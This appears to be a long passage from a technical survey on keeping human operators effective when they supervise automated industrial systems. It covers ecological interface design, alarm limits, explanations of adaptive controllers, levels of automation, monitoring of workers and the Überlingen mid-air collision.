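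Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring whether supervision still works. It may be failing if people spend less time on each review but still approve the same share of proposals. Another method is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. Bainbridge had warned against something similar, because operators stop trusting a computer that fails artificially often. In the 1993 experiment, however, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. Telling operators in advance that some errors are tests, and revealing each one straight afterwards, might reduce the damage to trust, but it would still take up time that a busy operator may not have. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that managers could use such records to monitor and grade their staff.

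Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and depend on the same attention that supervision wears down. The third is that well-aligned agents, which reliably pursue what people want, will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this and that current rules require human oversight anyway.

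Their replies are stronger on attention than on lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence they cite comes from people who write, code or make decisions with AI, and some of it is self-reported. It shows that people who hand work to an AI system may think less about that work, but it does not quite show that supervision itself wears them down. Unlike a programmer, a plant operator also has the advantage of a physical process to look at and instruments that the agent did not create. But a new operator whose only experience of a plant is approving an agent's proposals would never have had the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose.

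## Displays and explanations that show operators what the system is doing

Control-room screens usually show operators many readings but leave them to work out how the readings fit together. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* describes visits to three refineries with different control systems, where researchers examined the displays and interviewed operators. None of the systems helped operators make decisions; they only supplied data, which operators had to combine in their heads. This takes practice and an up-to-date picture of the plant, and long periods of successful automation erode both. A well-designed display can combine some of the data for operators.

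### Cognitive work analysis

The best-known method for designing such displays grew out of work at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where researchers began studying the reliability of nuclear plants in the 1960s, starting with the equipment. According to *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), the researchers then reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them occurred when operators faced unfamiliar situations that the designers had not anticipated. During normal operation, experienced operators could often make up for a poor display.

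Designers usually list the events that might happen and work out what information each one requires, but this method cannot cover an event that nobody listed. The Risø group instead described the purpose of the process, the physical laws that govern it and what its equipment can do. A fault breaks at least one of the relationships that normally hold in the process. Nobody can know in advance which one, so Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that the display has to show every relationship that matters to the plant's goals.

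This description is the first of five stages in cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen proposed and Kim Vicente developed further:

1. Work domain analysis describes the purposes and limits of the process.
2. Control task analysis identifies what somebody or something has to do to run it.
3. Strategies analysis compares different ways of doing each task.
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis shares out the tasks among people and machines.
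5. Worker competencies analysis lists the skills that people need.

Displays that use this method are called ecological. The word comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people and animals use what they see to control their movements. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that older control rooms typically had all the necessary data but did not arrange it to make relationships such as the balance of mass and energy stand out.

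### An ecological display for a rinse tank

Suppose the paint line has a tank of warm water for rinsing parts. It holds 1,000 litres and delivers 40 litres a minute at 60 °C, and the water enters at 15 °C. One controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep the level steady, and another adjusts the heater. A designer would describe the tank at five levels, which Vicente and Rasmussen call an abstraction hierarchy:

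| Level | In the rinse tank | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Deliver 40 litres a minute at 60 °C | Actual flow and temperature beside their targets |
| Abstract function | Water and heat cannot appear or vanish | Inflow, outflow, stored volume and heating power, drawn so that a mismatch is visible |
| Generalised function | Filling, heating, storing, delivering | A diagram of the four functions |
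| Physical function | The valve, heater and pump, and what each can do | Heater at 126 of 200 kilowatts |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | A plan of the hall |

Each level explains what the level below is for and how the level above works. The second level is the one that ordinary displays tend to leave out. Ignoring the heat lost through the walls, it consists of two equations:

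change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow

heating power = 3.14 kilowatts × inflow in litres per minute

A designer could draw inflow as a bar above a tank and outflow as a bar below it, and join the ends of the bars with a line. The line is vertical when the two flows are equal and leans when the level should be rising or falling.

Now the tank starts to leak 5 litres a minute. The controller raises the inflow to 45 litres a minute, which keeps the level at 1,000 litres and the temperature at 60 °C, so an ordinary display of level and temperature looks normal. On the ecological display the line leans, which means the level should be rising by 5 litres a minute, but the level is steady. The heater has gone up to 141 kilowatts, the right power for 45 litres a minute, so the missing water was heated before it was lost. The operator should check the tank and its outlet. If the heater had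 stayed at 126 kilowatts, the fault would lie before the tank, either in the inlet pipe or in a flow meter that reads too high, and the operator could not tell from the display which it was.

The operator in this example started at the abstract levels and worked down to a piece of equipment. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which expert programmers, electronics repairers and others searched for solutions in much the same way.

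They also give three rules for drawing the display. Operators should be able to act on it directly, for example by dragging the end of the inflow bar. Each visual cue should correspond to one real limit of the process. The whole hierarchy should be visible, so that operators don't have to reason about it from memory.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates the second rule. Operators judged the amount of cooling water in the reactor system by the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This method normally worked, but the level became unreliable when the coolant began to boil. The operators thought the pressurizer held a great deal of water when it was mostly full of steam. A cue that directly showed the coolant starting to boil would have remained accurate.

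The case for showing operators pictures rather than numbers rests partly on an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people were exactly right using arithmetic, but the answers they calculated were spread more than ten times as widely as those judged by eye. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but always close, which is arguably better in a control room.

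The method's inventors acknowledged that designers can only draw the relationships they know about, that some quantities have no sensor, and that all sensors are slightly wrong. If both flow meters on the rinse tank are accurate to 2 percent, their readings can differ by 1.6 litres a minute when nothing is wrong, so a leak of 1 litre a minute can't be distinguished from sensor error. There is also no standard look for designers to copy. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by one of the method's developers, calls the question in its title impossible to answer because the method is a way of exploring a problem and can lead to very different displays.

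### Tests with operators

Many early experiments used DURESS, a simulation of two heated reservoirs that resembles a larger version of the rinse tank. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* presents its experiment as the first to compare a display of this kind with another type. Research with DURESS produced some evidence that people need theoretical knowledge of the process to benefit fully from the display, so it cannot entirely replace the knowledge that operators lose.

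Greg Jamieson, one of the two critics who doubt that simple laboratory tasks predict complex work, ran a more realistic test. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (2007), professional operators dealt with several kinds of process event in an industrial simulator. Those with an ecological display finished faster and took fewer control actions than those with the plant's existing displays. Another group, whose ecological display also included information about their tasks, had the same advantages, diagnosed faults better and scored higher overall.

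This is good evidence for ecological displays, but it partly contradicts the theory. The reported improvement in diagnosis came with the display that added task information, whereas in theory showing the process itself should be especially helpful for diagnosis. In *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, Lau and Jamieson thought the shortage of such realistic studies might slow adoption in cautious industries like nuclear power.

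### The HUMANISM experiment

The French research project HUMANISM applied cognitive work analysis to a small Industry 4.0 factory. The factory combined a computer emulation of a teaching cell at the university in Valenciennes with two real mobile robots that supplied it. In the cell, shuttles carry products along a conveyor between production robots, and no central program directs the shuttles. Each production robot sends out a digital signal that attracts them. The attraction weakens with distance and when the robot is slow or has a long queue. The shuttles respond quickly to a breakdown, but it is hard to see why their many small reactions produce a particular traffic pattern.

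The project used three of the five stages of the analysis to design a workstation with four screens. A supervisor could strengthen or weaken a robot's signal with a slider, or send a shuttle to a different robot. About half the participants also had a decision support system. Its planning aid compared the robots' capacity with the work waiting for them, and its digital twin simulated the next stretch of production from the cell's current state so people could try out new signal strengths.

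Twenty-three students of robotics and control engineering took part, and the final data included 21 of them. They had a 30-minute presentation and 15 minutes of practice, then ran the cell for ten minutes. They had to make 15 products of three types and keep power use below a limit. After three minutes the limit began to drop to 65 percent of its original value. At five minutes a production robot broke down and was out of action for three minutes.

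The support made no significant difference to energy use or the number of finished products, but it did affect how people planned. Among those without it, 55 percent chose two products of each type for their first batch of six, while those with it chose more varied mixtures. In the second batch, 27 percent of those without support and 8 percent of those with it chose two of each, but the groups were so small that these figures represent about three people and one person. The more varied plans may mean that people were using the extra information.

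The participants' comments suggest why. They struggled to divide their attention between four screens, and redirecting shuttles left them little time for the planning tools. They wanted the picture of the cell to show each product's next destination and arrival time. They also asked for shuttles and robots that cooperated better without their help, and the researchers agreed. Better cooperation would free the supervisor's attention, but it would also take away some of the activity through which people learn how the cell behaves, as Bainbridge would have pointed out.

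Both groups had the displays produced by the cognitive work analysis, so the experiment tested the twin and the planning aid but did not compare cognitive work analysis with a conventional design. Ten minutes is also a very short time to master a self-organising factory.

### Two layouts for a distillation column

Rearranging the readings already on a screen takes much less work than designing a new display. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, a review by Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), describes a comparison of two layouts for a chemical process with a distillation column. The first layout matched the physical arrangement of the plant, so readings from the top trays (the perforated plates inside the column) appeared at the top of the drawing and readings from lower trays appeared further down. The second put all the tray temperatures together, because operators compare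 them to detect a disturbance. People performed better with the second layout.

The original study, *Enhancing Human Machine Interface design using cognitive metrics of process operators* (Shahab, 2023), based the new layout on eye tracking. One measure identified readings that people often used together, and another identified the readings they relied on most. An earlier study by the same research group, *Operator's Eye Gaze Analytics for Evaluating Usability of Human Machine Interfaces* (Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2022), shows how eye tracking can help. It recorded eight graduate students as they dealt with six disturbances in a simulated ethanol plant, shown on three screens. If someone's eyes often jump a long way between two related readings, the readings are probably too far apart.

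The result fits the ecological idea that relationships between readings matter more than the readings alone. But a layout based on people's eye movements during familiar disturbances is tuned to those disturbances, and an unexpected fault may connect two readings that nobody used to compare. A technician replacing a tray thermometer also needs the old layout, so the plant drawing should probably stay one click away.

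### Alarm management

An operator with 12 cells to watch spends most of the time not looking at any given display, so alarms are supposed to draw attention to problems the operator would otherwise miss. Alarm management involves deciding which conditions deserve an alarm, setting the limits and priorities, and checking afterwards how the alarms behave. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, reserve the word "alarm" for abnormal conditions that require a timely response from the operator, so a message that a batch has finished does not count as one.

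The process industries widely accept these limits for one operator's workstation:

| Period | Very likely to be acceptable | Maximum manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Day | about 150 alarms | about 300 |
| Hour (average) | about 6 | about 12 |
| Ten minutes (average) | about 1 | about 2 |

An alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and a plant should spend less than 1 percent of its time in one. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

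Even the accepted limits on alarm rates are demanding. In the reactor example, dealing with one rise in pressure took 5.5 minutes. Six such alarms an hour would take 33 minutes and 12 would take 66, so an operator could manage the higher limit only if most alarms were much easier to deal with.

Much of the work is removing alarms. If the oven's alarm sounds at 205 degrees and the air hovers around that temperature, the alarm can go on and off dozens of times. Engineers prevent this by letting the alarm reset only when the air has cooled to, say, 203. They also switch off alarms that make no sense in the machine's current state, such as a low-temperature alarm for an oven that is off.

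Alarm limits are harder to choose in adaptive systems. A low-temperature alarm fixed at 195 degrees sounds every time the paint line sends a batch that needs 190. If the limit instead stays 5 degrees below the set-point, the false alarms stop, but the alarm no longer warns operators when the set-point is wrong.

For the gradually clogging heater, an alarm's usefulness depends on the quantity it monitors. An alarm on air temperature below 195 degrees would sound on day 52, when the heater had already run out of spare power. An alarm on power above 80 percent would sound on day 38, but if a program moves work elsewhere whenever power passes 70 percent, it would never sound. An alarm on the heat delivered per unit of power would still work, because moving the load does not change the heater's efficiency. This quantity belongs to the abstract level of an ecological display.

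### What to communicate, and how urgently

In a system with several machines and people, designers have to choose what each one communicates to the others. Bengler, Damm and colleagues (2024), in *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II*, offer a framework for this. They describe every person or machine by the same seven levels. The top two are its values, such as safety and saving energy, and reflection, where it checks whether its beliefs are plausible. The other five might look like this in the paint shop:

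| Level | Information for the operator | When the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The order of batches for the day | At the start of the shift |
| Strategy | Work is about to move from oven 1 to oven 2 | Minutes before the move |
| Manoeuvre | Power is rising because a cold batch is due | As the power starts to rise |
| Reflex | The heating cut out at a safety limit | Straight after the event, since nobody could have acted in time |
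| Health | Oven 2's thermometer is a year past calibration | Before anyone relies on the thermometer |

Bengler and colleagues attach three measures to each piece of information. Criticality is the risk that the team will miss its goals if the message does not get through. Time stability is how long a value stays valid before the sender has to update it. The deadline is the longest acceptable time between sending the message and the receiver perceiving it.

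In the reactor example, even an instant alarm would come half a minute too late. The designers would have to find an earlier warning sign than the pressure or stop relying on the operator.

A sender should also include the uncertainty in what it reports. "Oven 2 is at 200 degrees" and "oven 2 is at 200 degrees, give or take 8" call for different decisions about a batch of delicate parts. Bengler and colleagues adopt four requirements for the drawing: software can compute it, users can tell unambiguously what it means, they have learned how to read it, and they can take it in with little effort. A green light that stays on both when the oven is working properly and when the network connection has failed does not meet the second requirement.

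Their main example is a simulated flight from Sacramento to Los Angeles. Within about a minute and a half, the captain was unsure of a new radio frequency and then missed an instruction to climb faster. Both times the first officer, who was not responsible for the radio, supplied the missing information. The first time, he noticed the captain's confused look, a cue with no obvious equivalent in factory software.

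Bengler and colleagues hope that virtual twins, simulations of both the machine and the person, could provide one. The machine's twin would run alongside the plant and pick out the few facts that matter for the next decision. The person's twin would estimate what the operator has noticed and understood. For example, if the operator last opened the heater's page before its gain doubled, the twin could infer that they still expect the old response, and the display could highlight the change.

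The second twin is more speculative. One such model has reproduced how drivers' performance suffers when two mental tasks interfere, and researchers can partly infer mental load from brain activity. But Bengler and colleagues accept that eye movements, heart rate and brain signals show only a person's general state. Finding out whether someone has understood a particular message still requires asking them. Pilots confirm that they have understood instructions by repeating them back. Factories could already do something similar by having operators type in a new set-point instead of clicking "OK".

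In their framework, Bengler and colleagues want the display to highlight exactly what is relevant to the current decision, partly because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Vicente and Rasmussen instead want it to show every important relationship, because nobody can foresee which will break. Software that selects what is relevant will probably select badly in situations its designers did not foresee. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the relationships visible in a form that takes little effort to check, like the line beside the rinse tank, and let the software highlight some of them.

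Automation makes it harder to choose what to display. Van Paassen and colleagues observe that as automation takes over more of a vehicle's control, the functions it handles become less relevant to the operator's display, which can focus on longer-term matters. This saves the operator's attention, but given the clogging heater and Flight 006, a sensible display would leave out only the controller's individual commands and still show how much more the controller can correct.

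### Explaining an adaptation while it happens

An ecological display can show that the paint shop's program has shut down a working oven, but not why. Most of the reasons are already in the knowledge store of the MAPE-K loop, so the program could show an explanation with one part for each step:

- Monitor: oven 1 needs 35 kilowatts to hold 200 degrees. It used to need 20.
- Analyse: this misses the energy goal.
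- Plan: moving the work to oven 2 costs 25 kilowatt-hours of warming up and saves 15 kilowatts afterwards. With five hours of work waiting, the move saves 50 kilowatt-hours.
- Execute: oven 2 is warming up. Oven 1 will turn off when its last parts come out.

An operator who knows that the last three hours of work are about to be cancelled can see at once that the saving shrinks to 5 kilowatt-hours, and may think the move is not worthwhile. Whether the operator can then stop the move depends on how the designers divided authority.

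The other adaptive designs need different explanations. A predictive controller can show its planned power for the next half hour beside the batch it is preparing for. The self-tuning heater can show that its gain has doubled because the air seems to respond half as strongly, but it should list both possible causes, worn elements and a loose thermometer. In an auction between machines, somebody has to collect the bids from several programs before a display can show them.

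To explain a trained model's output, engineers often use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the inputs. Shahab and colleagues cite the method's use in explaining a fault detector. Suppose a detector estimates the chance that a heater is dirty. It gives 10 percent without any readings, 40 percent with the power reading alone, 20 percent with the temperature alone, and 90 percent with both. The power reading raises the estimate by 30 points if it is included first and by 70 if it is included second, so its credit is the average, 50. The temperature raises it by 10 or 50, so its credit is 30. The two credits add up to the full rise of 80 points.

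Twenty readings have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. The result explains only the detector's calculation, so if the thermometer is loose, the explanation will still show 30 points coming from a false reading.

User tests show that explanations change behaviour. Shahab and colleagues report a test in which people made machine maintenance decisions with an automated adviser. Some got no explanation, some learned why the system made its recommendation, and some also learned why it had not recommended the alternative. Explanations cut decision times significantly and increased trust. Shahab and colleagues take this as confirmation that people who understand the reasoning become more confident and decisive. But faster decisions and greater trust are improvements only if the advice is right, or if people still notice when it is wrong.

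Explanations can increase operators' trust and accuracy while causing them to miss more of the system's errors. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 85 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, and so decides correctly 90 times. With explanations, the operator accepts all 90 right ones but also 8 wrong ones, and decides correctly 92 times. The operator now catches only 2 of the 10 errors instead of 5. If accepting a wrong recommendation can ruin a batch and rejecting a right one causes a ten-minute delay, the explanations have made things worse. A useful test should therefore include wrong recommendations and count how many of them operators catch.

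In another study that Shahab and colleagues cite, by contrast, users lost trust in the system. A model diagnosed faults in lithium-ion batteries and explained its predictions, but users often noticed that the predictions did not match the batteries' actual condition. Shahab and colleagues suggest that the users may not have known the model's limitations, and want longer trials to see whether trust grows. But the users may have been right to trust the model less. A plant manager should want trust to fall when operators see wrong predictions, and these users could spot the errors because they could compare the explanations with the batteries.

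Shahab and colleagues list four practical obstacles: limited computing power, closed software from suppliers, strict manufacturing rules in the drug industry, and the expense of adapting explanations to operators with different levels of skill. Most industrial displays are still the same for every operator.

### Displaying a controller that nobody can read

The explanation of the oven shutdown is faithful because it gives the figures the program used. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such figures, so any short explanation of its policy is incomplete.

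One option is a simpler rule that imitates the controller. Near 200 degrees, an engineer might find that a learned oven controller behaves almost exactly like this:

power = 20 + 4 × error

Such a rule is easy for an operator to use and may be accurate for months. But it has been shown to match the controller only in the conditions where the engineer compared the two. The operator would discover any difference outside those conditions during an upset, when a wrong expectation does the most harm. The display should show the range in which the rule holds and remove the rule when the system leaves that range.

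Another option is to run the trained controller on a digital twin and show operators the valve movements it would make over the next half hour. If the controller no longer learns, the simulation uses its real policy rather than an approximation, so any errors come from the twin's model of the plant and its forecast of disturbances. Operators can see an unusual movement in advance, but not the reason for it. For the distillation column that Yokogawa automated, this would at least let operators check whether the controller was about to do what they expected.

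The ecological display avoids much of the problem because it describes the process rather than the controller. The water and heat in the rinse tank must balance whether a person, a formula or a neural network is turning the valve. On a distillation column, the liquid that goes in must come out as product or accumulate inside, and an operator can see it accumulating without understanding the control policy. Operators can detect many faults this way, but they can't predict what the controller will do about them.

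## Dividing decisions between people and machines

An operator who can see that a controller is about to ruin a batch needs the authority and enough time to stop it. Designers determine both when they decide which choices the software makes alone, which it refers to a person, and how long it waits for an answer.

### Levels of automation

Most schemes for dividing authority go back to a list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In its best-known wording, it runs roughly like this:

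1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
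9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it calculates that it should.
10. The computer acts alone and ignores the person.

The person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at levels 6 and 7. From level 8 upwards, the operator may never learn that the system made a decision. Low levels also have a drawback. According to Sidorenko and colleagues, factory assistance systems built from software agents often stop at level 2, which leaves the operator with all the authority and most of the work.

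Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the list more seriously than expected. A single number is a poor description of a machine that does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Software for the paint oven might read the label on a drum of paint, compare the required temperature with the current one and adjust the heat, all without help, but let the operator choose the set-point.

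Parasuraman and colleagues propose choosing levels of automation by looking first at how they affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They put people first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

### One temperature change at four levels

Suppose the paint oven is holding 190 degrees when drums of a new paint arrive. Each drum has a radio tag that gives the baking temperature as 200 degrees. The oven warms by 2 degrees a minute, so it would need five minutes to reach 200.

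| Level | Who proposes 200 degrees | Who approves it | Who can undo it | What happens if the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator, from the data sheet | The operator | The operator | The batch waits |
| 5 | The software | The operator | The operator | The batch waits |
| 6, with a ten-minute veto | The software | Nobody has to | The operator can veto the change for ten minutes, then reset the oven | Heating starts after ten minutes |
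| 7 | Nobody; the software just acts | Nobody | The operator can reset the oven | Heating starts at once |

Suppose the supplier put the wrong tags on the drums, and the paint in them turns yellow above 195 degrees. At level 1 the operator may well notice, because reading the data sheet is part of the job. At level 5 the operator has full authority but will catch the mistake only by checking something other than the tag. If the approval screen takes its figures from the tag, the figures will all agree, and the operator will reasonably click "OK".

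At level 7 the paint is spoiled two and a half minutes after the heating starts, but the operator in the reactor example took four and a half minutes just to reach a decision. Level 6 allows twelve and a half minutes, which is enough for someone who sees the message immediately. But when one operator looked after 12 cells, the cells waited an average of 16 minutes for that operator, who would therefore often miss the deadline.

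Resetting the oven also cannot restore paint that has already yellowed. If underbaked parts can go back in the oven but overbaked ones are scrap, the plant could use level 7 for lowering the temperature and require approval for raising it. The right level then depends on the direction of the change as well as the type of decision.

### SmartFactoryKL's case for stopping at level 4

Scales of industrial autonomy are usually numbered like those for self-driving cars, from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where the plant needs nobody. In between, software takes over single functions, then limited areas, then a whole process within fixed boundaries. These levels do not correspond to Sheridan's, or to Tavčar and Horváth's four levels of freedom to adapt. A plant at level 4 of industrial autonomy could need a person's approval for one decision and carry out another unless a person vetoes it.

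*Production Level 4*, a brochure from SmartFactoryKL, a non-profit association in Kaiserslautern, Germany, describes factories where machines negotiate and make many decisions themselves, but the person on site has final authority and can question any decision. The association deliberately stops short of level 5, the top level, where factories run without people. It neither expects nor wants such factories.

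SmartFactoryKL gives two kinds of reason, one of which is ability. It says that people perceive well, adjust work stations to new products better than robots do, and will always have empathy and creativity, which robots never can. Ability is a weak basis for a permanent rule, because the rule would stop applying wherever a machine caught up. According to Yokogawa's figures, its learned controller already sets the valves of one distillation column better than people did.

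The other reason is that people are responsible for what the factory does, so they must be able to intervene. This reason is more convincing because it would still hold if the machines were better at the work. But the association also says that the person on site understands every production process and can follow every machine decision at all times. Bainbridge thought operators could not do this even with the process computers of 1983. The association relies on software to make the data understandable, but its brochure reports no test of whether people understand it.

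### Adaptive automation and Operator 4.0

Any fixed level of automation will be wrong some of the time. An operator who checks proposals carefully on a quiet morning may approve them without checking when three machines have stopped. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. It differs from self-adaptation, in which a system changes itself.

For the operator with 12 cells, a simple version might work like this:

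- While fewer than three cells are waiting for help, the software asks for approval of every set-point change (level 5).
- When three or more are waiting, routine changes go ahead unless the operator vetoes them (level 6).
- The software returns to asking for approval once the queue has stayed below two for ten minutes.

The gap between the two thresholds stops the system from switching back and forth, as the separate reset temperature did for the oven's alarm. The trigger here is a measurement, the length of the queue, but it could also be an event, such as a fire alarm, or a model's forecast that the next hour will be busy. The same method can also hand tasks back to operators when little is happening, which would give them some of the practice that Bainbridge feared they would lose.

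Either the operator or the software has to decide when to switch between levels of automation. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis supervised by Kaber, treats this as a separate design choice. If the operator decides, switching adds a task when they are least able to take one on, and in laboratory comparisons people who had to turn the automation on themselves reported a higher workload. If the software decides, the operator may not realise that it will now act unless they object. This is mode confusion, caused by a switch that was meant to help the operator.

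Operator 4.0, a vision published in 2016, applies the idea to the whole job. It divides factory work into four generations: manual work, work assisted by computer tools, work alongside robots, and work in which machines help "if and as needed". In the third generation, engineers fix the amount of automation when they design the process, while in the fourth it varies with the worker's skill and current condition. A beginner gets detailed instructions and a lot of automatic support, which the system withdraws as the beginner improves. The system also gives an expert more support when they are tired at the end of a shift.

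Machines can help people physically, for example with a powered frame for lifting. They can also extend the senses, such as by turning vibration into audible sound, or support thinking, such as by suggesting a diagnosis. Software trained on bodily measurements would detect when somebody needs help. This proposal had not been tested in an experiment, and it depends heavily on that detection working.

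### People inside the MAPE-K loop

A self-adaptive plant monitors, analyses, plans and executes by itself, but a person could take part at several of these stages. An operator might report something the sensors missed, correct the analysis or choose between plans. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) describes a doctoral project on how to involve people in these ways without losing the system's ability to adapt. The project builds on earlier work with small drones, in which people and machines make decisions together during a mission.

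The main difficulty is that people and machines work at different speeds. Suppose the paint shop's program completes a round every ten seconds, and an operator takes four minutes to judge a proposal to move work to the second oven. The program could complete 24 rounds in that time, and conditions in the shop may change. If the program waits for approval, it stops adapting, but if it carries on, the operator may approve a plan that no longer fits.

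Attaching conditions to the approval could avoid this problem. Moving the work saved energy only if more than an hour and 40 minutes of it was waiting, so the operator could approve the move "as long as two hours of work remain", and the program could check how much was left just before acting. Pfister also cites a proposal for preparatory notifications, which warn people that a decision is coming so that they can turn to it in time.

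People and machines can also reach different decisions, and the loop needs a rule for such cases. Pfister intends to write these rules in a restricted form of ordinary language that both people and machines can use. A planned experiment will use a virtual reality headset to show people different amounts of information about what a robot is going to do, and will measure their mental load and performance. The project began in 2024 and the 2025 paper is a research plan, so there are no results yet.

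### The cost of monitoring workers

A system that adjusts to its operator has to observe the operator. Some of this monitoring can save lives. In Pfister's example, a factory detects an accident from a worker's position, movement and breathing, and sends help. But a manager could use the same measurements to find out who is slow. As an example of misuse, Pfister cites Amazon, which monitored warehouse workers to assess their performance.

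The measurements are also less reliable than adaptive automation needs. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, September 2026) describes a network of wearable sensors that continuously predicted physical fatigue in 43 workers at a manufacturing site. Its predictions became much worse when the researchers applied a model trained on one demographic group to another. Mental load is even harder to measure, and a 2025 review cited in the survey found no reliable method for assessing it across different workplaces. Brain sensors are intrusive and sensitive to movement, and questionnaires interrupt work.

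Even a fairly good detector of operator overload would often report an overload that isn't there. If an operator is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and the detector judges correctly in 90 percent of cases whether the operator is overloaded or not, 1,000 checks will produce on average 45 correct reports of overload and 95 false ones. If the software takes over a decision after each report, about two thirds of its interventions will take work away from an operator who was coping.

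Workers may also resist a system that changes their tasks based on bodily measurements. Pereira and colleagues warn that when it does this without explanation, workers start to fear for their privacy and their jobs, and come to distrust the system. That distrust is reasonable if nobody has told them who sees the data.

A factory can avoid some of this by measuring the work. Queue length and the number of unanswered alarms are good indicators of how busy an operator is, and neither requires a heart monitor. These measures would not detect illness or exhaustion, and a manager could still use them to compare employees, but they reveal much less about a person's body, so a plant should probably try them first.

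### Operators, managers and the "human in the mesh"

The discussion so far has covered one person and one system, but a factory has many of both. In *Symbiotic Integration of Human Activities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fantini, Leitao and colleagues distinguish the "human in the loop", typically an operator at a machine, from the "human in the mesh", typically a manager who plans production across the network. Here "in the loop" describes where somebody works, not whether the system waits for their approval.

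Operators and managers both detect problems, decide what to do, do it and describe it afterwards, but they need different information. When a new paint arrives, the operator has to know which program to run and whether the parts look right, and the manager has to know whether the change will delay other orders. The operator has to watch one process constantly, while the manager can check in occasionally but needs more elaborate analysis. Sometimes one needs the other's permission, for example when an operator wants to rework a damaged part.

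In one example from Fantini and colleagues, a production manager changes quantities such as set-up time on a screen, and software simulates the effect on each station. The software learns from the manager's past choices and shows only the most promising options, which is level 3 on Sheridan's list. This saves time and leaves the final decision to the manager, but only among the options the software shows. An unusual problem may call for an option that the manager has never chosen before, and the software may leave it out.

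Cimini's group at the University of Bergamo tried to fit both roles into one design. Cimini, Pirola and colleagues, in *A Human-in-the-loop manufacturing control architecture*, first traced five ways to organise a factory:

1. Operators talk to each other or pass paper around, and each knows mainly their own machine.
2. They use separate computer systems for stock, planning and so on.
3. A central system gathers the information and controls production, but reacts slowly to events on the floor.
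4. Machines also negotiate with each other, and control can shift between the centre and the floor.
5. All people and machines share live data through the cloud.

Their architecture for the fifth arrangement, published in 2020, has three layers. The physical layer contains machines and the people beside them. The cyber layer contains digital twins, analysis tools and the people who use them. A control layer between the two contains software agents that represent the physical objects, including the operators, and negotiate using sensor data.

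People therefore work above and below the layer where the machines negotiate, but not in it. Whether they have real authority depends on how a company uses the design. In a strict hierarchy, the person in the cyber layer decides and the person on the floor carries out the decision. With good mobile tools, the person on the floor could make short-term decisions instead. The architecture permits both, and Cimini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right division requires detailed knowledge of each factory. They also warn that people and machines acting together could behave in ways nobody designed, some of them dangerous.

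### Conflicting commands at Überlingen

Giving more people authority over a system can make it less safe, as an air accident in 2002 showed. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate by radio, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

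The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's repeated order to descend, while the Boeing's crew followed their on-board system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. The controller did not know what the two on-board systems had advised. He was covering two workstations alone, and technicians had taken part of the ground warning system out of service for maintenance. German investigators found that the rules on whether to follow the controller or the on-board system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

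The on-board systems at Überlingen only gave advice, so people had the final say. This did not help, because three groups of people had the final say at once and each acted on different information. *Beyond Levels of Automation (2024)* calls for consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility. The controller was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but he could not do so because he did not know what the systems had advised.

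People in a factory could easily give conflicting commands to the same machine without knowing it. For example, an operator might approve 200 degrees for a new paint while a manager, looking at the electricity bill, caps the oven's power. The oven settles below 200, and each thinks the other's software is faulty. The plant needs an order of precedence that everybody knows beforehand, perhaps safety limits first, then product quality, then energy. It also has to show each person the commands the others have given.

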